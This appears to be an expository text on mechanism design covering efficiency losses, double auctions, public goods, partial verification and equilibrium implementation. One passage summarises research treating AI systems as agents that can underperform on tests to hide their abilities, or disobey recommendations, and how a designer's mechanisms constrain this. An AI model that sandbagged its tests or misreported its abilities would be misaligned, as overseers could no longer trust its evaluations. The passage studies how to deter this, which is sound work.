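Sometimes there is no status quo. Suppose a college must give three students a large room, a small room and an attic, without payments, and all three rank the rooms in that order. On a scale where the attic is 0 and the large room is 1, the small room is worth 0.9 to Ana and 0.1 to Ben and Cara. The highest possible total is 1.9, with Ana in the small room. Under random serial dictatorship, the students take turns choosing in a random order, so nobody gains by choosing anything but their favourite remaining room. Each student is equally likely to get each room, so the total averages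 1.37, or 72% of the highest possible.

If zero instead meant having no room, and every student valued the attic at 5 points, the figure would be 97%. But the college will never leave anyone without a room.

Gonczarowski and Segev propose a measure that needs no status quo. They scale each person's utility so that the person's worst Pareto-optimal outcome is 0 and their best is 1. The inefficiency of an outcome is the highest possible total utility minus the outcome's total, divided by the number of people. For the three students it is 0.18, regardless of how they value having no room.

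They derive this measure from six axioms. Among other things, the axioms require that the inefficiency of a lottery be the average inefficiency of its results, that the order in which people are listed not matter, and that some outcome have an inefficiency of zero. Only this measure satisfies all six, apart from the choice of unit. They used it to prove that no truthful mechanism based only on rankings can reduce the worst-case inefficiency of random serial dictatorship by more than 28%. The percentage is meaningful because it compares two losses, and any added constant has already cancelled out of each.

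The measure uses no reference point, but it defines the gap between each person's best and worst outcomes as the same size. If two students want the same one of two rooms, both allocations therefore have an inefficiency of zero, even if the worse room would make one student ill and only mildly annoy the other.

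## When the loss shrinks or disappears (1985 to 2026)

The bicycle's buyer and seller can reach at most 84% of the first-best gains, but that figure depends on the details of the sale. There are only two traders, one of them owns the whole bicycle, and neither person's value gives any clue to the other's. They deal once, and neither can prove their own value or check the other's. Changing one of these conditions can shrink or eliminate the loss, but adding people who must all share one decision can make it much worse.

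### Many buyers and sellers

Suppose m people each have a bicycle to sell and another m people each want one, with all values spread evenly from $0 to $100. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) extends Myerson and Satterthwaite's method to find the best mechanism for such markets. The mechanism pairs the buyers who value a bicycle most with the sellers who value theirs least, but blocks any pair whose gain from trading is too small. The minimum gain is $25 with one trader on each side, $18.41 with two and $3.99 with twelve. Twelve buyers and twelve sellers could gain $288 in total on average, and they lose about 50 cents of it under this mechanism.

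The loss falls so fast because usually only the pair with the smallest gain from trade might fail to trade. If it does, the loss is at most the minimum gain, roughly $50/m. Total gains grow in proportion to m, so the share lost is roughly proportional to 1/m². For other priors with well-behaved virtual values, Gresik and Satterthwaite proved that the share falls at least about as fast as (ln m)/m² and conjectured that the true rate was 1/m².

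The best mechanism's rules change with the prior, and Gresik and Satterthwaite doubted that any real market works that way. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, studied an auction with fixed rules. The price is the (m + 1)th lowest of all the bids and asks. Sellers who asked for less than this price sell, and buyers who bid at least this price buy. A seller does best to ask honestly because her ask never sets the price at which she sells, but a buyer bids less than his value because his bid can set the price he pays.

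How far a buyer bids below his value depends on the competition. If a buyer with value v raises his bid b slightly, he gains v − b when the raise wins him a bicycle he would have missed, but he pays slightly more whenever his own bid sets the price. If values are spread evenly and the other buyers bid honestly, these effects cancel when v − b = b/m, so his best bid is m/(m + 1) times his value. It is also an equilibrium for every buyer to bid this way.

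With two buyers and two sellers, a buyer who values a bicycle at $90 bids $60, and one who values it at $75 bids $50. If the sellers ask for $20 and $55, the price is the third-lowest of the four numbers, $55, and only the $60 bidder buys. The other buyer and seller miss a $20 gain from trade. With twelve traders on each side, the $75 buyer would bid about $69.

| Traders on each side | Loss under the best mechanism | Loss in the buyer's bid auction | Loss at a fixed price of $50 |
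|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 16.1% |
| 12 | 0.17% | 0.18% | 12.6% |

The fixed price does badly because it doesn't depend on how much people want to trade. If too many buyers accept $50, a lottery decides who gets a bicycle, and a buyer who would gain $2 has the same chance as one who would gain $45. The share of the gains lost falls only in proportion to 1/√m.

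Satterthwaite and Williams proved that, for any prior, buyers underbid by an amount that falls at least as fast as 1/m in every equilibrium where sellers are honest and all buyers use the same strategy. Requiring honest sellers excludes the no-trade equilibrium in which buyers bid nothing and sellers ask for the maximum. In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (1994), Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams extended the result to double auctions in which both sides misreport, and proved that the loss falls at least as fast as 1/m². According to *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 2002), no plausible mechanism has a faster rate when each is judged on the prior that is worst for it.

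These results cover markets with independent values where each trader wants or owns one unit. They also describe a rate, so they guarantee little for a market with few traders and an unfavourable prior. Liu, Qin and Wang also bounded this worst case for matching markets.

### Giving up the least valuable trade

McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, found a rule that makes honesty a best choice for every buyer and seller, whatever the others do. Suppose four buyers value a bicycle at $90, $80, $60 and $30, and four sellers at $10, $30, $50 and $95. Three trades are worthwhile. The rule first tries $62.50, the price halfway between the fourth buyer's and fourth seller's values. The third buyer would refuse that price, so the rule cancels the third trade. The two remaining buyers each pay $60, the third buyer's value, and the two sellers each receive $50, the third seller's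 value. The market maker keeps the $20 difference.

If the fourth seller's value had been $85, the halfway price would have been $57.50. All three pairs would have accepted it, with no loss of welfare.

The $60 buyer could get a bicycle by bidding $70, but he would then pay $62.50. In both cases the people who don't trade set the prices, so nobody who trades can improve their own price.

When the rule cancels a trade, it cancels the least valuable one, so with k worthwhile trades it keeps at least 1 − 1/k of the gains. Here it keeps $130 of the possible $140, well above the guaranteed two-thirds. As *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) points out, the guarantee is zero when k is 1. A single buyer and a single seller never trade under this rule.

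The gains also include the market maker's share, which can be nearly all of them. *SBBA* (2016), which presents a variant of McAfee's rule that leaves the market maker no money, describes markets where the buyers are almost identical and so are the sellers. If ten buyers value a bicycle at about $100 and ten sellers at about $0, McAfee's rule completes nine trades, and the market maker takes nearly all of the $900 in gains.

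The loss depends most on the number of traders on the shorter side of the market. *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain* (2011) simulated markets with 25 buyers and 25 sellers, and all the auctions achieved more than 99% of the gains. When buyers far outnumbered sellers, McAfee's rule did about 5% worse than one that cancels the last trade only some of the time. *A Dominant Strategy, Double Clock Auction with Estimation-Based Tâtonnement* (Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2019) presents a truthful auction for people who trade several units each. It never runs a deficit, and under conditions on the prior its loss vanishes as the market grows.

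### The reserve that saves every trade

A designer with outside money can keep all the trades, and may want to know the largest bill to expect. In the bicycle sale, the simplest Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule costs $16.67 on average, but $100 when the buyer's value is $100 and the seller's is $0. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, found the rule with the smallest worst case. It keeps efficient trade and strategyproofness, and requires that nobody expects to lose by taking part. For the bicycle, it adds two charges to the simplest rule:

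1. In a market with very many such buyers and sellers, the price would be $50. The buyer pays an extra charge equal to the amount by which the seller's report falls below $50, minus $12.50.
2. The seller pays a charge equal to the amount by which the buyer's report exceeds $50, minus $12.50.

Each charge averages zero and depends only on the other person's report, so both people still have reason to report honestly and take part. In the worst case for the simplest rule, the buyer and the seller each pay $37.50 extra, which cuts the bill from $100 to $25. The bill never exceeds $25, because the gain from a trade is at most the amount by which the buyer's value is above $50 plus the amount by which the seller's is below it. The average bill is still $16.67.

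The buyer and the seller now carry some of the risk. For example, a buyer who values the bicycle at $10 pays $37.50 for it if the seller values it at $0. Le and colleagues proved that in larger markets, the gap between the smallest possible ceiling and the average deficit shrinks exponentially with the number of traders.

### Many people and one public good

A group making one shared decision does worse as it grows. Suppose some neighbours could paint a shared hall for $100 per person, and each values the paint at an amount equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $300. The average value is $150, so painting is almost always worthwhile in a large group.

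In a large group, though, one person's report almost never changes the decision. Anyone who claims to value the paint at $0 gets it anyway, so nobody has a reason to report a higher value. The group can collect money only by sometimes refusing to paint when it should.

Larger groups must refuse to paint more often to meet the budget condition. A person with value v has a virtual value of 2v − 300, and these virtual values must average at least $100 per person over the cases in which the group paints. The average value in those cases must therefore be at least $200. As the group grows, its average value is more likely to be close to $150 and less likely to reach $200.

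| Number of people | How often painting is worthwhile | How often the second-best rule paints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 8% |
| 25 | 99.8% | under 1% |

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved this for any yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose. If types are independent and some mild conditions hold, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that a yes would be efficient. The result contradicts the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely will always reach the efficient outcome. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) concludes that "the free-rider problem is, at bottom, a participation problem".

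A developer who needs land from many owners has the same difficulty. Suppose ten owners each value their plot at between $0 and $100,000, with values spread evenly, and a developer would pay $75,000 per plot for all ten but nothing for fewer. The sale is worthwhile more than 99% of the time, but the best voluntary mechanism completes it only about 21% of the time. Each owner asks for more than her plot is worth to her because she knows that the others' values will probably decide whether the sale happens. Compulsory purchase avoids this hold-out problem by removing the participation constraint.

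In Mailath and Postlewaite's setting, the cost grows with the population. Martin Hellwig showed in 2003 that if the cost stays fixed, the second best approaches the first best as the population grows. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, located the boundary between these cases by showing that the most a voluntary mechanism can collect grows in proportion to √n. In the painted hall, this maximum averages about $69 × √n, or $6,900 from 10,000 people who together value the paint at $1.5 million. A large enough population can therefore afford a good whose cost grows more slowly than √n, but not one whose cost grows faster.

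For affordable goods, Xi and Xie proposed a rule that requires the designer to know only the average value, not the whole prior. The group provides the good unless the total of the reported values falls below its expected level by more than a set margin, which grows slightly faster than √n for a group of n people. Reporting honestly is each person's best choice whatever others report, and nobody ever loses by taking part. In large populations the payments cover the cost on average, and the share of welfare lost goes to zero as the population grows.

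A private firm may do worse still if it has no prior. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, studied a firm that plans first for the least profitable combination of types, then for the next least profitable, and so on. When it sells ordinary goods or runs an auction, the firm chooses an efficient rule. With a public good and a large population, it provides the good with appreciable probability only when nearly everyone values it highly. If it provided the good whenever that was worthwhile, no single person with a high value would affect the decision, and the firm could charge such people only the low value. It therefore withholds the good in other cases so that a high report can affect whether the good is provided.

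### Shared ownership

Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that the loss between two people can disappear if neither owns the whole object at the start. Suppose two partners own the bicycle equally, their values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and they want to part. Each writes down a price, and the one with the higher price takes the bicycle and pays the other partner half the average of the two prices.

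In equilibrium each partner writes a price equal to two-thirds of their value plus $16.67. Someone who values the bicycle at $80 writes $70, and someone who values it at $20 writes $30. Both misstate their values, but the partner who values the bicycle more always writes the higher price and therefore gets it.

Both partners also want to take part. A partner who values the bicycle at v ends up with $16.67 + v²/200 on average, compared with v/2 from keeping half the bicycle. The gain is smallest for a partner who values it at $50, who still gains $4.17.

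A sole owner can only sell, so she always has a reason to exaggerate her value. A half-owner may end up buying or selling, so she has a reason to understate her value in case she buys and to overstate it in case she sells. At a value of $50 these incentives cancel, and she writes $50.

Unequal shares also work up to a point. If one partner owns a fraction r, the least eager type of that partner is the one with value 100r, and needs an average payoff of at least $100r² to take part. Adding the rents of both partners shows that efficient parting is possible whenever

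r² + (1 − r)² ≤ 2/3,

which means that the larger share can be at most about 79%. For a sole owner the left side is 1, and the difference from 2/3 accounts for the $16.67 that an outsider would have to pay. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer proved that when all partners' values come from the same prior, equal shares allow an efficient parting for any prior and any number of partners, while sole ownership never does.

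### Bets on what others report

When values are correlated, so that one person's value gives a clue to another's, the designer can use one person's report to check another's. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) showed that a seller can then often earn as much as if she knew every bidder's value.

Suppose a painting is worth either $100 or $200 to each of two bidders, and the two values match three times out of four. In a second-price auction, a $200 bidder makes a profit of $100 when his rival's value is $100, which happens a quarter of the time, so his average profit is $25. A $100 bidder makes nothing. Now suppose each bidder also takes a bet in which he pays $37.50 if his rival bids $200 and receives $12.50 if his rival bids $100.

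A $200 bidder usually faces another $200 bidder, so the bet costs him 0.75 × $37.50 − 0.25 × $12.50 = $25 on average. A $100 bidder usually faces another $100 bidder, and his bet averages zero. On average, every bidder now breaks even and the seller collects the painting's full value to the bidder who wants it most. A bidder's own bid does not affect his bet, so honesty is still optimal in every case. The seller could also return some of the money as a flat payment without changing anyone's incentives.

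The method works if each type has distinctive beliefs about the others, meaning that no type's beliefs are an average of other types' beliefs. No bet can single out a type whose beliefs are such an average. For example, two people with the same beliefs but different values would accept exactly the same bets, so bets can't tell them apart. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, found that whether the condition on beliefs usually holds depends on which family of priors one assumes.

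A more practical problem is the size of the payments. If the two bidders' values match only 51% of the time, each bidder has to pay about $1,250 when the rival bids $200 and receives about $1,200 otherwise, over a painting worth at most $200. These payments grow without limit as the correlation approaches zero. Even if the values match 75% of the time, a $100 bidder who faces a $200 bidder loses the auction and still pays $37.50. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), Jacques Robert showed that the result fails if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability, meaning they cannot pay large sums. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that the result is also impossible in general if no bidder may lose money after the fact.

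The same kind of bet can make trade between many buyers and sellers fully efficient. *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2013) compares such a mechanism with the buyer's bid auction in markets with correlated values. In the efficient mechanism, buyers who fail to trade still have to pay an amount that does not shrink towards zero as the market grows. Their total losses therefore rise without limit, and so does the largest subsidy the mechanism may need. The buyer's bid auction never runs a deficit or makes anyone lose money, and the share of gains it misses falls at least as fast as 1/m². The paper concludes that the efficient mechanism's extra gains can be very costly even in fairly small markets.

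### Many decisions at once

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that people who face many similar decisions together can approach the first best without bets or extra payments. Their mechanism limits how often each person may claim each type.

In Myerson's example, when the price is halfway between the two reports, a seller who values the object at $0 gains $15 on average by claiming $80. Now suppose the buyer and seller trade ten such objects, and under the limit the seller must label exactly five of them "$0" and five "$80". If she labels an object worth $0 to her "$80", she must also label one worth $80 "$0". On average, she earns $15 more on the first object but $55 less on the second, because she will probably sell it at a loss.

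The argument holds for any rule that is efficient on average. Because of the quota, the others face the same mix of reports however a person assigns the labels. If reassigning the labels helped that person, it would hurt no one else, so the rule could not have been efficient.

Quotas force some false reports because the real types rarely match the expected frequencies exactly. On average, each person has to mislabel about 12% of the objects when there are ten, 4% when there are a hundred, and 1.3% when there are a thousand. The loss therefore disappears as the number of decisions grows, if the decisions are independent and the designer knows how common each type is.

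### Lies that people cannot tell

So far every type could pretend to be any other. Suppose instead that the seller in Myerson's example values the object at $80 only because she has a written offer for that amount. She can hide the offer, but a $0 seller has no offer to show and so cannot claim $80. The first best then becomes possible. The $20 buyer pays $20, and the $100 buyer pays $40 to a $0 seller and $80 to an $80 seller. By claiming $20, the $100 buyer would save $20 when the seller has no offer and miss a $20 gain when she has one, so he gains nothing by lying.

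In 1986 Green and Laffont studied mechanisms for people who can tell only some lies, and found that the revelation principle can fail. Suppose 17-year-olds can pass for 18 and 18-year-olds can pass for 19, but 17-year-olds cannot pass for 19. A club wants to admit only people who are 18 or 19. If it admits only those who claim to be 19, the 18-year-olds lie and the club gets exactly the members it wants. No rule under which everyone tells the truth can do this, because it would have to admit people who claim to be 18, and the 17-year-olds would then lie to get in. Green and Laffont proved that the principle holds if, whenever one type can pass for a second and the second can pass for a third, the first can also pass for the third.

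A designer may also be able to check claims at a cost. Suppose a university has one new post and two departments want it. Each privately knows what the post would be worth to the university there, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100. Checking a claim costs $10. Choosing a department at random yields $50 on average, and always checking the higher claim yields $56.67 after paying for the check. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman proved in 2014 that the best rule favours one department, which gets the post without a check unless the other claims more than about $45. If the other does, the university checks the higher claim and gives that department the post if the claim is true. This rule yields about $59.65 on average, against a first best of $66.67. Neither department can gain by lying, because the favoured one's claim doesn't affect whether it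 gets the post unchecked, and a department that is checked gets the post only if its claim is true.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies partial proof to AI systems that act for people. The designer knows neither what such a system is trained to pursue nor what it can do, so the system's type includes its abilities as well as its goals. A system can understate its abilities by underperforming on a test, but it cannot overstate them, because it cannot pass a test that is beyond it. This one-way ordering satisfies Green and Laffont's condition.

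Bergemann and colleagues proved a revelation principle for this setting. The designer needs to consider only mechanisms that ask the system for its type and then recommend an action that the reported type can carry out. Reporting honestly and following the recommendation must be at least as good for the system as misreporting, disobeying, or doing both. Compared with the standard problem, the designer has fewer lies to deter but also has to deter disobedience.

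How much the designer can achieve depends on how ability and goals are related. In one application, the designer uses test results to decide which actions to permit each system. If more capable systems have goals closer to hers, she can do as well as if she knew each system's type. If their goals are further from hers, the tests don't help, and her best choice is to give every system the same permissions.

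With several AI systems, the designer can also use bets like Crémer and McLean's, which reward each system according to what the others report. Large stakes are less of an obstacle than with human bidders, because rewards to an AI system need not cost money and have no upper limit. If the systems hold distinct beliefs about one another, the designer can in principle achieve any outcome.

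## Guaranteeing that every equilibrium is at least as good as the recommended outcome (1984 to 2026)

So far, a mechanism's loss has mostly meant the loss when people follow the designer's recommendation, which in a direct mechanism is to tell the truth. Truth-telling is an equilibrium of the second-best mechanism, but there may be others, and some can be much worse.

Suppose Rosa and Tom bid in a second-price auction for an object worth $10 to her and $1 to him. Rosa bids $0 and Tom bids $20, so Tom wins, pays nothing and gains $1. Rosa could win only by bidding more than $20, and would then pay $20 for something worth $10 to her. Neither can gain by changing their bid, so this is an equilibrium, and it loses $9 of welfare. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, show that the auction has a region of such equilibria. In this example, Tom wins in equilibrium whenever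 Rosa bids less than $1 and he bids more than $10. If no value can exceed $20, it is also an equilibrium for Tom always to bid $20 and Rosa always to bid $0, whatever they believe about each other's values.

The second-best rule for the bicycle has a similar weakness. It allows a trade only if the reported gain is at least $25. If the buyer always reports $0 and the seller always reports $100, they never trade, and neither has a reason to report differently, because neither can bring about a trade alone.

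A mechanism partially implements a rule if at least one equilibrium gives the intended outcomes, and fully implements it if every equilibrium does. Maskin and Sjöström, in a survey of implementation theory, use the full sense, which requires the equilibrium outcomes to coincide with the intended ones. A designer who cares only about welfare could accept a weaker guarantee, that every equilibrium is at least as good as the recommended outcome, but most of the known guarantees are about full implementation.

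### Strategyproof rules with only good equilibria

Rosa's bid of $0 is weakly dominated, which means that another bid would never do worse and would sometimes do better. For example, bidding $10 would win her the object if Tom bid less than that. Tom's bid of $20 is weakly dominated too, so economists can dismiss the bad equilibrium by assuming that nobody makes weakly dominated bids. But Rosa loses nothing by bidding $0 while Tom bids $20, so a cautious designer may want a rule that does not depend on this assumption.

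Rafael Repullo showed in 1985 that a strategyproof mechanism can still produce the wrong outcome, because agents may have several dominant strategies, some of which lead to it. Adding messages to the mechanism can sometimes eliminate those bad strategies, but the enlarged mechanism then still has bad Nash equilibria. He suggested judging mechanisms by all their equilibria instead.

Saijo and colleagues combined the two standards by calling a rule securely implementable if some mechanism gives everyone a dominant strategy that leads to the rule's outcome, and every Nash equilibrium leads there too. They proved that a rule qualifies exactly when it is strategyproof and meets one further condition. If each person would do equally well by reporting truthfully, given the others' false reports, then the false reports must produce the same outcome as the true ones.

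The second-price auction fails this test. When Tom bids $20, Rosa does equally well bidding $0 or her true value of $10, because she loses either way. When Rosa bids $0, Tom does equally well bidding $20 or his true value of $1, because he wins for free either way. Yet the bids of $20 and $0 give the object to Tom, while honest bids would give it to Rosa.

For yes-or-no decisions where values can be any number, no efficient rule guarantees that every equilibrium is at least as good as the recommended outcome, even if an outsider covers every shortfall. Suppose Jack values the painted room at $200 and Jill at $150, and the simplest Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments apply. If both report $0, neither person's value alone reaches the $300 threshold, so the room stays unpainted and they miss a gain of $50. The general proof works the same way, by lowering two people's reports until neither can change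 the decision without the other.

This guarantee is easier to achieve when the decision can vary by small amounts. Suppose Jack and Jill have to set a thermostat, and each person's discomfort, in dollars, is the square of the difference between the temperature and their ideal. Jack's ideal is 18° and Jill's is 22°. The rule sets the average of the two reports and charges each person the other's reported discomfort. If Jill reports r and the temperature is y, Jack bears a total cost of (y − 18)² + (y − r)². This is smallest when y is halfway between 18 and r, which happens only if Jack reports 18. Honesty is therefore his only best reply, whatever Jill reports. The same holds for her, so the only equilibrium is for both to report honestly.

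When people divide a cake and pay for their shares, Saijo and colleagues' version works if it is never efficient for one person to get the whole cake. Otherwise, there can be a bad equilibrium in which one person exaggerates how much they want the cake and gets all of it, while the others claim to want almost none.

Bad equilibria are hard to avoid without payments. The five residents who chose a bus stop by taking the median position could all claim to live at position 10. The stop would go there, and no resident could move it by changing only their own claim. Saijo and colleagues proved that for preferences of this kind, a securely implementable rule that always picks a single option must have a dictator, meaning one person whose favorite among the options the rule can pick is always chosen.

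### Extra messages that expose a joint lie

Demski and Sappington (1984), in *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents*, found that the best contracts between a company and two employees had an honest equilibrium, but also another that both employees preferred and that left the company worse off.

For example, two managers each run a plant where conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and the two plants' conditions match three times out of four. In good conditions, making one unit costs a manager $5 of effort and making two costs $20. In bad conditions, one unit costs $15 and two cost $40. The company wants two units from good plants and one from bad plants. It pays each manager $20 for making two units. For making one, it pays $20 if the other manager also made one and nothing if the other made two.

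If both are honest, a manager with bad conditions receives $20 three times out of four, which on average just covers the $15 cost. A manager with good conditions breaks even by making two units. Making one would take $5 of effort and earn $20 a quarter of the time, so it is no better. But if both managers always make one unit, each always receives $20, so a manager gains $15 in good conditions and $5 in bad ones. Neither wants to make two units, and the company gets less output while paying $20 per manager instead of an average of $17.50.

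Demski and Sappington's remedy was to make the right output a dominant strategy for one of the managers. In the example, the company could pay the first manager $15 for one unit and $30 for two, whatever the second does. The second manager's honest choice is then a best reply, but the company pays the first manager $10 more whenever conditions are good at the first manager's plant.

Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping Agents from "Cheating"*, found a remedy that costs nothing. The company offers one manager some extra output levels, and the manager's choice among them shows how far the other is cheating. Suppose the first manager may make slightly more than one unit, at about the same effort. The company pays the first manager $25 for this if the second made one unit, and charges the first manager $20 if the second made two. When the second manager is honest, the option isn't worth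 taking, because a first manager with bad conditions would expect only $13.75 from it, less than the $15 from making one unit.

When the second manager always makes one unit, the option pays $25 instead of $20, so the first manager takes it. The contract then pays the second manager nothing for one unit, so the second manager no longer gains by cheating. Ma and colleagues proved that a payment scheme of this type can leave only one equilibrium. Because nobody uses the extra options in that equilibrium, the company never pays for them.

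In *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, Palfrey and Srivastava (1989) give a smaller example with two traders. The rule should choose allocation A if the first trader's type is a, and allocation B if it is b. Type a prefers A, type b is indifferent between them, and the second trader prefers B. If the first trader always claims to be type a, the outcome is always A, which is inefficient when the true type is b. The direct mechanism can't prevent this, because the second trader has only one possible type and so has nothing to report.

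Palfrey and Srivastava gave the second trader a message that swaps the two allocations. If the first trader always claims type a, the second now asks for the swap and always gets B. A type-a trader then has to claim type b to get A. If nobody randomises, two equilibria remain, and both give the right allocation. Either the first trader reports honestly and the second doesn't ask for the swap, or the first reports the opposite type and the second does ask for it. In another equilibrium, the first trader tosses a coin over the report and the second tosses one over the swap, so the allocation is random.

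Their general theorem applies when there are at least three people with private values, none of whom is ever indifferent between all the options. For any Bayesian incentive compatible rule, there is then a mechanism whose only equilibrium outcome is that rule, as long as nobody uses weakly dominated messages. Because it requires at least three people, the theorem doesn't cover a single buyer and seller.

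Without the assumption about dominated messages, the requirements are stricter. Matthew Jackson proved in 1991 that, with three or more people and some conflict of interest, a rule can be fully implemented exactly when it is incentive compatible and satisfies a condition called Bayesian monotonicity. This condition requires that, for every joint lie that leads to a wrong outcome, someone can object by proposing a different rule. The alternative must not benefit any type of that person when everyone else is honest, but must benefit at least one type when the others are telling the joint lie, so the designer can trust the objection. In the managers' contract, the extra output level plays this role.

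Yan (2025), in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, constructs a case in which nobody can flag false reports until one person learns more. Two of three people each claim the type they don't have. The third doesn't know their types, and their reports look to her, on average, just like honest ones, so no alternative rule could raise her payoff only when they lie. Yan then gives her a clue about one of the others' types that is right two times out of three. If she gets one of the two possible clues, proposing an alternative raises her payoff from 3.44 to 3.78 when the others are lying and lowers it from 3.56 to 3.22 when they are honest. She therefore proposes it only when they lie.

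Such information can't help a designer who needs only one good equilibrium, because honest reporting must be optimal after each clue, not just on average.

### Games in which the highest number wins

Many early proofs of full implementation relied on mechanisms in which each agent names a whole number along with their other messages. If the messages conflict in certain ways, whoever names the highest number gets their favourite outcome. Such a conflict can't be an equilibrium, because anyone who didn't win would rather have named a higher number. Jackson criticised this device in 1992.

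Jackson objected that such a game removes bad outcomes only by leaving people without a best choice, and that it gives no reason to expect good outcomes if people do end up in a conflict. He showed that if a designer may use endless chains of messages, each dominated by the next, practically any rule can be implemented in undominated strategies, even one that gives people clear reasons to lie. He proposed allowing only bounded mechanisms, in which every dominated message is dominated by some message that is not itself dominated. Under that restriction, a rule with a single outcome for each set of types can be implemented in undominated strategies only if it is strategyproof.

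In *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988), Moore and Repullo showed that a game with three rounds can implement almost any rule when there is at least one private good. They assume that the agents know each other's preferences and only the designer doesn't, so the result does not cover a buyer and a seller who cannot see each other's values. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 1992 that finite mechanisms can come arbitrarily close to a wide range of rules. Their mechanisms split the decision into many small parts and impose a small fine on whoever departs from the truth first. In 1994 Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava found that bounded mechanisms can implement many rules if people play a Nash equilibrium and also avoid dominated messages.

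### Punishments can be too harsh

Quotas, which limit how often each person may claim each type, can also rule out bad equilibria. Boukouras and Koufopoulos (2015), in *Efficient Allocations in Economies with Asymmetric Information*, note that all equilibria of Jackson and Sonnenschein's quota mechanism approach the first best as the number of decisions grows. Boukouras and Koufopoulos themselves studied a single decision in which everyone knows exactly how many people have each type, but not who has which.

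Suppose a firm has ten workers and everyone knows that four are skilled. A skilled worker produces $40 an hour and an unskilled one $20. The firm gains nothing from a training course. For a skilled worker, taking it is as bad as losing $5 an hour, and for an unskilled worker, $10. If exactly four workers claim to be skilled, the firm pays them $40 each. If any other number do, everyone who claimed to be skilled must take the course and receives $28. Anyone who claims to be unskilled always gets $20.

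An honest skilled worker gets either $40 or $28 − $5 = $23, both more than $20. All four skilled workers therefore claim their skill, so any false claim pushes the number of claims above four. An unskilled worker who lies then gets $28 − $10 = $18, which is less than $20. In the only equilibrium, everyone is honest and nobody takes the course.

If the firm instead paid everyone nothing whenever the number of workers claiming to be skilled was wrong, there would be a bad equilibrium in which four unskilled workers claim to be skilled and the four skilled workers claim to be unskilled. The number would be right, and a skilled worker who told the truth would make it wrong and be paid nothing. Boukouras and Koufopoulos proved that suitably mild punishments exist whenever the first best treats people of the same type alike and different types trade off some pair of goods differently.

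### The optimism in the revelation principle

The revelation principle lets a designer replace any mechanism with a truthful one, but the replacement may have extra equilibria. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, asked what a designer has to assume about equilibria for this replacement to be harmless. In the model, the designer values a mechanism based on all the equilibrium payoffs it could give her, and the value must lie between the worst and the best of them. A pessimist uses the worst, an optimist uses the best, and others use something in between. Small changes in the payoffs must have only small effects on the value.

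Whitmeyer proved that a mechanism designer can restrict herself to truthful direct mechanisms in every environment only if she always assumes that the best equilibrium for her will be played. If she doesn't know the prior, she must also assume the one that is best for her.

Consider two agents whose types are 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. Each reports a type, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent's payoff is 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The designer gets 3 if both are honest, 1 if both lie and 0 if only one lies.

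Joint honesty and joint lying are both equilibria, since each agent wants to do what the other does. In every other equilibrium, each agent lies half the time. The designer then gets 3 a quarter of the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. Her only possible equilibrium payoffs are therefore 3 and 1.

Now Whitmeyer adds a third message, C, which leads to outcomes with the following payoffs for the agent who chooses the row.

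| Agent's message | Other is honest | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Sending C is better than lying whatever the other agent does, so nobody lies. Once nobody lies, telling the truth is better than sending C, so honesty is the only equilibrium and the designer gets 3. Nobody sends C, but its availability removes the bad equilibria.

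No direct mechanism can achieve this. For each pair of types, only one outcome gives the designer 3, so an agent's two types must send different reports for her to get it. A direct mechanism has only two reports per agent, so no report is left for the outcomes with C. A direct mechanism that gives her 3 must therefore be the original one, perhaps with the labels switched. A designer who values a mechanism at the midpoint of her equilibrium payoffs would value the original at 2 and the mechanism with the extra message at 3. Whitmeyer also shows that any direct mechanism with an equilibrium payoff close to 3 has another close to 1.

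In this example, an agent cares whether the other has lied, so payoffs depend on both types. Whitmeyer constructs a similar example with private values, so the principle can fail even under the usual assumptions of auction theory.

### Side bets that leave only honesty

The conclusion changes when the designer can use payments. Suppose each agent has finitely many types, types are independent, values are private, payoffs are linear in money, and the designer knows the prior and can set any payments. Whitmeyer proved that for any equilibrium of any mechanism in which people willingly take part, there is a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest reporting and which gives the designer a payoff as close as she likes to the one she gets in the original equilibrium.

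The method adds side bets to the payments. Suppose Jack and Jill each value the painted room at either $80 or $200, with equal probability. They paint only if both report $200, and then pay $150 each. Honesty is an equilibrium, with an average total gain of $25. But both always reporting $80 is also an equilibrium, and then they never paint.

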